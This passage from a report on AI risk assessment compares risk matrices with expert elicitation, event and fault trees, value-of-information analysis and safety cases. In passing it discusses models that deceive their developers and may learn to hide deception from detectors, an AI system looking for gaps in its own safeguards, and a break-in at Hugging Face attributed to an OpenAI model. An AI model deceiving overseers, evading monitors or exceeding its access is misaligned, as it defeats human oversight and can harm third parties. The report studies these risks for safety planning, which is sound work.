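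The same study gives 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they always happened together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to infer an overall probability, since they didn't ask for one and the risks are probably correlated. A panel that wants an overall probability has to ask for it directly.

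These are good reasons to distrust a number given without its definition and range, but weak reasons to prefer a matrix. In the outbreak forecasts, the median was 0.3% and the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, which shows that the experts barely agreed. On the pathogen matrix, nearly all of those answers would fall into the "unlikely, catastrophic" cell, so the panel would appear unanimous.

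None of these AI studies had a similar panel fill in a matrix for the same questions, so the evidence that structure improves judgements comes mostly from other fields. Researchers could run this comparison cheaply by randomly assigning experts to use a matrix, an ordinary discussion or IDEA to rate the likely results of upcoming safety tests. They could then check which group ranked the results most accurately.

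### Eliciting one cell

Dung and Mai marked representation engineering as failing under early deception, but the mark means only that the chance of failure is not negligible. A funder could replace it with a number as follows.

1. Check that the number could change a decision. Dung and Mai's table has 49 cells, nearly as many as the 50 estimates that SaferAI wanted from each expert, so it makes sense to start with the few cells on which a choice depends.
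2. Define the condition, the method and the failure, and ask for a frequency. For example: "Imagine 100 models as capable as the best public model of December 2026, all of which learned to deceive their developers early in training. The developers apply representation engineering, using up to 5% of the training budget. How many of the models still deceive them six months later?" A range around a count is easier to understand than a range around the chance of a single event.
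3. Ask separately how likely early deception is. One answer serves the whole column.
4. Recruit eight to twelve people, including some who work on the method, some who doubt it and some with good forecasting records. Keep a list of who declined.
5. Set about ten test questions that experiments will soon answer, such as how many deliberately deceptive test models a detector will catch. Collect 5%, 50% and 95% estimates.
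6. Send everyone the same evidence, then collect private answers to IDEA's four questions, with reasons.
7. Discuss the meaning of the question first and the evidence second. If there are several groups, exchange their arguments before anyone answers again.
8. Collect private second answers, and keep the first ones to see how much the discussion narrowed the spread.
9. Average the experts' distributions with equal weights. Repeat the calculation with performance weights, and report both results if they would lead to different decisions.
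10. For a portfolio, ask one more question: of the models on which representation engineering fails, on how many would debate fail too?

Suppose the panel's median estimate is that representation engineering would fail on 70 out of 100 models, with a 90% range of 35 to 95, and the panel puts the chance of early deception at 30%. The chance that deception arises and representation engineering fails is then 0.3 × 0.7 = 21%, or between about 10% and 29% over the panel's range. If debate would also fail on 40 of those 70 models, the chance that deception arises and both methods fail is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%.

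The matrix cell could then show "70 in 100 (35 to 95), ten experts", followed by the experts' main disagreement, perhaps over whether training against a deception detector teaches models to hide their deception. It should also list the experiment that would settle the disagreement, so that the funder knows when to ask the panel again.

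## Which other methods can replace or repair a grid?

A company that no longer trusts its risk matrix can repair it or switch to another method. Repair is cheaper, and weather forecasters have probably made the most progress with it.

### Clearer cells

The UK Met Office and several other weather agencies use risk matrices to decide which warnings to issue. In *Warnings based on risk matrices*, Taggart and Wilke (2025) found faults in this approach and designed a stricter one.

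One method for issuing weather warnings gives every class numerical boundaries, because otherwise two forecasters with identical probabilities could issue different warnings. In its example for heavy rain in Sydney, "likely" means a chance of 40% to 70%, and severe rain means more than 150 mm in a day.

They also make the severity classes overlap, so "moderate or worse" includes all severe and extreme rain. Separate classes can hide danger. For example, if a yellow warning requires at least a 10% chance of rain in any one class, a forecast of 9% each for moderate, severe and extreme rain would produce no warning, although the chance of at least moderate rain is 27%. A forecast of 11% for moderate rain and nothing worse would produce a yellow warning.

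Finally, forecasters rate every severity class instead of picking one cell, and use the highest colour as the warning. AI companies could easily copy this. Suppose an AI-assisted attack on hospital networks has a 12% chance of killing at least 100 people and a 0.5% chance of killing over 10,000. On the pathogen matrix, an assessor who rates only the worst case gets yellow, and one who rates only the milder case gets red. If each assessor rates both columns and takes the highest colour, both get red.

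Taggart and Wilke's rule that the lowest likelihood class should never trigger a warning suits AI less well. They use it because a disaster always has some small chance of happening, so the warning would be permanent. The pathogen matrix breaks this rule, so taken literally, it would require extra safeguards for every model. Splitting the "unlikely, catastrophic" cell would fix this too.

### Ranges and strength of knowledge

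Assessors can also mark a range of cells, much like the box Duijm suggests drawing around a point. If the cells lead to different actions, the company has to learn more or decide how cautious to be.

A range still doesn't show how good the evidence is. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven recommends rating the strength of knowledge separately, using much the same tests as the bubble diagrams, such as whether the experts agree. For example, a 1 in 200 estimate might come from decades of records for a laboratory fire but from five people's opinions for a pathogen attack. If the knowledge is weak, a company could move the risk up one likelihood class, which would turn the pathogen attack from yellow to red.

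For catastrophic AI risks, it is more useful to rate how much is known about each step towards the harm. A company can test thousands of times whether its filter blocks a dangerous request, but it can only guess how many people would try to misuse the model.

### Scoring the people who fill in the matrix

Taggart and Wilke also devised the risk matrix score, which checks forecasters' ratings against what happened. For each severity class and each probability boundary t, a forecaster gets a penalty in two cases:

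- The event happens, but the forecaster put its probability below t. The penalty is 1 − t.
- The event doesn't happen, but the forecaster put its probability at t or above. The penalty is t.

The score is a weighted sum of these penalties, so lower is better. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. For example, if the boundary is 10% and the forecaster thinks the probability is p, rating it above the boundary has an expected penalty of 0.1 × (1 − p), and rating it below has an expected penalty of 0.9 × p. The first penalty is smaller exactly when p is over 10%.

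*The Risk Matrix Score*, a tutorial for the `scores` software library, simulates three forecasters who issue warnings of extreme heat over 10,000 days. The one with the most information scored 0.07, the one who knew only the seasonal pattern scored 0.19, and the one who knew only the long-run climate scored 0.40. The order stayed the same when the score counted only the boundaries that affect the final warning.

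Catastrophes are too rare for this to work directly. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 5% and the boundary is 1%. A forecaster who always rates the chance below 1% has a 60% chance of getting a perfect score after ten years and beating a colleague who correctly rated it higher. Companies could use the score for smaller, more frequent events, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks that cause more than $10 million in damage.

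### One pathway as a cell and as an event tree

An event tree starts with an initial event, such as an attempted attack, and follows the steps that could turn it into harm. Assessors give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities along a branch to get the chance of reaching its end. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar structure for misuse. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

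The next table applies this to criminals who use a company's model to attack hospital networks. It combines attackers and attempts into one number, and all the figures are invented.

| Input | Best guess | 90% range | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 4 | 0.4 to 40 | 100 |
| Chance that an attempt gets past the model's safeguards | 10% | 3.3% to 30% | 9 |
| Chance that it then shuts down a hospital network | 10% | 5% to 20% | 4 |
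| Chance that the shutdown causes mass deaths | 20% | 10% to 40% | 4 |
| Deaths if it does | 1,000 | 200 to 5,000 | 25 |

Assessors who use only the best guesses get a yearly chance of 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8%, with 1,000 deaths. This falls in the green cell for "unlikely" and "major" on the pathogen matrix, so the company releases the model under ordinary monitoring.

The company can use the ranges in a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer thousands of times draws a random value for each input and multiplies the values. If the inputs vary independently and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), the yearly chance of a mass-death attack has a 90% range of about 0.05% to 12% and an average of 2.7%. The average is far above 0.8% because the high values raise it more than the low values reduce it. At 2.7%, the risk is yellow, so the company must add safeguards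 and get an executive's signature.

Using ranges instead of best guesses would also change what the company spends. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $100 million a year and halves the number of attempts that get through, and the company is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one death. With best guesses, the expected toll is 8 deaths a year, so the safeguard prevents 4 and is worth $40 million, less than it costs. With ranges, the expected toll is 51, so the safeguard prevents about 26 and is worth $257 million, more than it costs.

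A careful assessor could enter 2.7% in the matrix and also get yellow, so the improvement comes from the ranges more than from the tree. But few people could average five such ranges in their heads.

The number of attempts contributes the most uncertainty. If the other inputs keep their ranges, the expected toll is about 2 deaths a year with 0.4 attempts and 193 with 40. Even excellent tests of what a model can do would do little to reduce this uncertainty, because they mostly inform the next two rows of the table.

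### What better information is worth

Value-of-information analysis estimates how much a decision would improve if the decision-maker knew more. It needs a list of options, the value of each outcome and a probability distribution for whatever is uncertain. The result is the most that the decision-maker should pay for the additional information.

In the hospital example, the extra safeguard is worth its cost only if there are more than about four attempts a year. With its current knowledge, the company should buy the safeguard, but if it learned there would be only one attempt, it could save most of the $100 million by not buying it. Averaged over the possible answers, knowing the exact number of attempts is worth about $29 million. Knowing the death toll of a successful attack is worth $13 million, and knowing how often attempts get past the safeguards $4 million. Knowing either of the other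 two probabilities is worth only about $0.3 million, because the answer would almost never change the decision.

For a funder, this is a better guide to research than a rating of a subject's importance. The main weakness is that the analysis covers only the value of answers to questions already in the model. A study of criminals' plans might reveal a kind of attack that nobody had considered, and the $29 million doesn't include the value of that discovery.

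### Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Fault trees work backward from a failure to its causes. Suppose dangerous help reaches a criminal if a filter and a monitor both miss the request, or if someone steals the model. If the filter misses 10% of requests, the monitor misses 5% and the chance of theft is 1%, the chance that both safeguards miss is 0.5% and the total chance of failure is about 1.5%. Halving the filter's misses lowers the total to about 1.2%, while halving the chance of theft lowers it to 1.0%. A matrix with a single cell for "dangerous help" would not show that theft contributes more of the risk.

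Fault trees suit machines whose parts have known failure rates. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers can't divide a neural network into such parts, and that an AI system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree.

Simple trees can also give wrong estimates when one hidden cause affects several steps, just as one bad scenario can make several safety methods fail. In the hospital example, multiplying the 10% chances for the two steps gives a 1% chance that an attempt gets past the safeguards and shuts down a network. But suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and have a 55% chance at each step, while the rest have a 5% chance. The average for each step is still 10%, but 3.25% of attempts succeed at both steps.

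A Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram of causes and effects in which each item has a probability for every combination of its causes. Here, the attacker's skill would affect both steps. Investigators can also update the network with new evidence. If they learn that an attacker got past the safeguards, the probability that the attacker is skilled rises from 10% to 55%. However, the number of estimates needed grows quickly with the number of causes. An item with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities unless the designer finds a simpler rule, and data for them is seldom available.

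### Risk models built for AI

Nuclear engineers and space agencies combine such tools in probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and severity of many possible accidents. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted this method for AI. Assessors go through a list of a system's abilities, knowledge, access and possible effects on society. They imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible. They consider harmful tasks that the AI might do well and useful tasks it might do badly.

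The assessors then split each scenario into steps and estimate each one from whatever evidence exists. For example, if testers got past a filter 30% of the time, that is partial evidence for one step. The tool gives the whole scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels.

A standard table then converts these into a risk level from 0 to 9. The method meant to replace the matrix therefore still uses one, though it is much better documented. The table's top eight likelihood levels cover probabilities from certainty down to one in a trillion, so each spans a factor of about 30 on average. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that, for events with no precedent, giving broad bands is more honest than giving exact probabilities. They also accept "a mediocre answer to the right question", preferring wide coverage to detail.

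The summary for each group of abilities uses the highest risk level in that group, as NVIDIA's preliminary score does. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the method keeps the highest estimate. This is a sensible precaution, but if the estimates kept at each of three steps were three times too high, the final probability would be 27 times too high.

SaferAI estimates damage in dollars. Its researchers first choose which scenarios to model. In their cyberattack example, they start with 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, then narrow these down using past incidents and plausibility. They then estimate each step with and without AI, with help from expert panels, and combine the estimates by simulation.

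Murray and colleagues built nine such models of cybercrime. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently benefited more from AI. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, so a company that watched only for more successful attacks would miss part of it.

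Dollar estimates also let a regulator set a numerical limit, which can't be compared with a rating like "High". The US aviation authority, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once per billion flight hours.

The models' main weakness is that few of their numbers can be checked. The team tested one reviewer, a cybersecurity expert, by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities he was reviewing, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is reassuring, but a reviewer who can spot a false number about ordinary cybercrime might miss one about an attack that has never happened.

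Choosing how finely to divide the steps is also hard. Small steps are easier to estimate and match with a benchmark. But Murray and colleagues warn that they can leave out routes an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate, and that experts may picture different mechanisms at each step. The combined result may then not describe any attack that could really happen.

### Plans that do well in several futures

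Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed, is useful when experts can't agree on probabilities at all. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and prefer plans that do acceptably well in most of them. A funder could compare three safety portfolios like this, again with invented numbers:

| Portfolio | Harm prevented if misuse is the main danger | Harm prevented if deceptive models are the main danger | Largest regret |
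|---|---|---|---|
| All on misuse filters | 60% | 5% | 45 points |
| All on detecting deception | 10% | 50% | 50 points |
| Split between them | 45% | 35% | 15 points |

Regret is the difference in value between a plan and the best plan for a given future. The split portfolio is not the best plan for any single future, but its regret is always small. It also has the highest expected value whenever the probability that misuse is the main danger is between 30% and 67%. Two experts who put that probability at 35% and 65% could therefore fund the same portfolio without settling their disagreement.

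The method still needs estimates of how well each plan would work in each future, and these may be as uncertain as the probabilities it avoids. The results also depend on which futures are included, because adding an extreme but very unlikely one can make almost any plan look bad.

### Safety cases

A safety case replaces the matrix's rating, which records only a conclusion, with an argument supported by evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to deployment in a given context, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies it to decisions about development. For the hospital attack, a company might claim that releasing the model adds little risk because its filter stops most requests for help and its monitor catches the rest before they do damage. It would then have to give evidence for each part of the claim, such as test results,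 and show that the parts together support the conclusion.

However, a long argument can be unreliable even when each of its claims is probably true. If a case depends on ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. If the claims are not independent, that chance could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues also note that high confidence in the conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every claim it depends on.

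The people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 for training runs address this problem. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn described the guidelines in detail (卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*). The documents have to cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it. Then:

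- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- A run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, the company prepares to pause every affected run.

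The dissenting report is probably the most valuable of these, and a company could easily require one for its risk matrix. The veto is weaker protection than it sounds, because everyone who holds one works for the company. The procedure also can't settle how much risk is acceptable, so two leaders could agree on every fact in a safety case and still vote differently.

A safety case also stops applying when the situation changes. OpenAI uses sandboxes to contain models during research, but an argument that relies on a sealed sandbox doesn't cover the risk once staff start using the model outside it.

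### Objections to using numbers

A precise figure can mislead people even when it is published with its uncertainty, because a board that sees "2.7% (0.05% to 12%)" may remember only 2.7%. The average is also very sensitive to the ranges. If the experts in the hospital example had put the number of attempts between 0.2 and 80 instead of 0.4 and 40, with the same best guess of 4, the expected toll would have doubled from 51 deaths a year to 101. Hardly anyone can say which of those ranges is right, so an analyst who wanted a particular answer could get it by adjusting the ends of the range, which are the least visible numbers in the model.

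Missing pathways are a more serious problem, because the uncertainty ranges for the listed steps don't cover them. An event tree for criminal misuse would have had no branch for the Hugging Face break-in, because the attacker was OpenAI's own model. Assessors can add a branch for "other routes", but its probability will be little more than a guess. Matrices can miss pathways too, although an assessor who rates "harm from cyberattacks" as a whole may allow for some that a detailed tree leaves out.

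Attackers also adapt, while the probabilities in a tree usually stay fixed. If a criminal has a 10% chance of getting past a filter and tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is 65%. Halving the chance per try to 5% lowers this only to 40%, and a patient criminal can try more often. Others may switch to a competitor's model. A tree based on one attempt with one method will therefore overstate what a safeguard achieves. An AI system that looks for gaps in its own safeguards raises the same problem, because its past failure rates would be poor predictors of future ones.

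Finally, Wisakanto and colleagues admit that a deep assessment can be too demanding for urgent decisions or small organisations. OpenAI had only a few days of test results when it decided that Astra might be Critical, which is too little time to convene experts and build a risk model from scratch. AI systems can supply estimates faster, but in SaferAI's study they predicted a lower total risk than human experts did and were more certain of their answers. The gap in predicted risk grew as the assumed abilities of the AI being assessed increased, which makes these estimates a poor basis for judging the most capable models.

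These objections matter less when the numbers are used only to check whether one option is clearly better than another, rather than to get an exact answer. In the hospital example, the safeguard would still be worth buying if the expected toll were half as large.

### Do people decide better with these methods?

No published study seems to have tested whether people make the same AI safety decision better with a matrix or with one of these alternatives. Murray and colleagues point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from qualitative to quantitative assessment. Both became much safer, but engineering, training and regulation also improved, so the history doesn't show how much quantitative assessment helped. The heat-warning simulation doesn't show whether another method would work better, because all three forecasters used the same matrix and differed only in what they knew.

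Researchers could use the risk matrix score to compare event trees and matrices fairly, because anyone can convert an event tree's probabilities into matrix cells and score both. To test whether better forecasts lead to better decisions, they could also give the users of each method an imaginary budget for safeguards against the coming year's AI-assisted cyberattacks, then compare how much damage their choices would have prevented.
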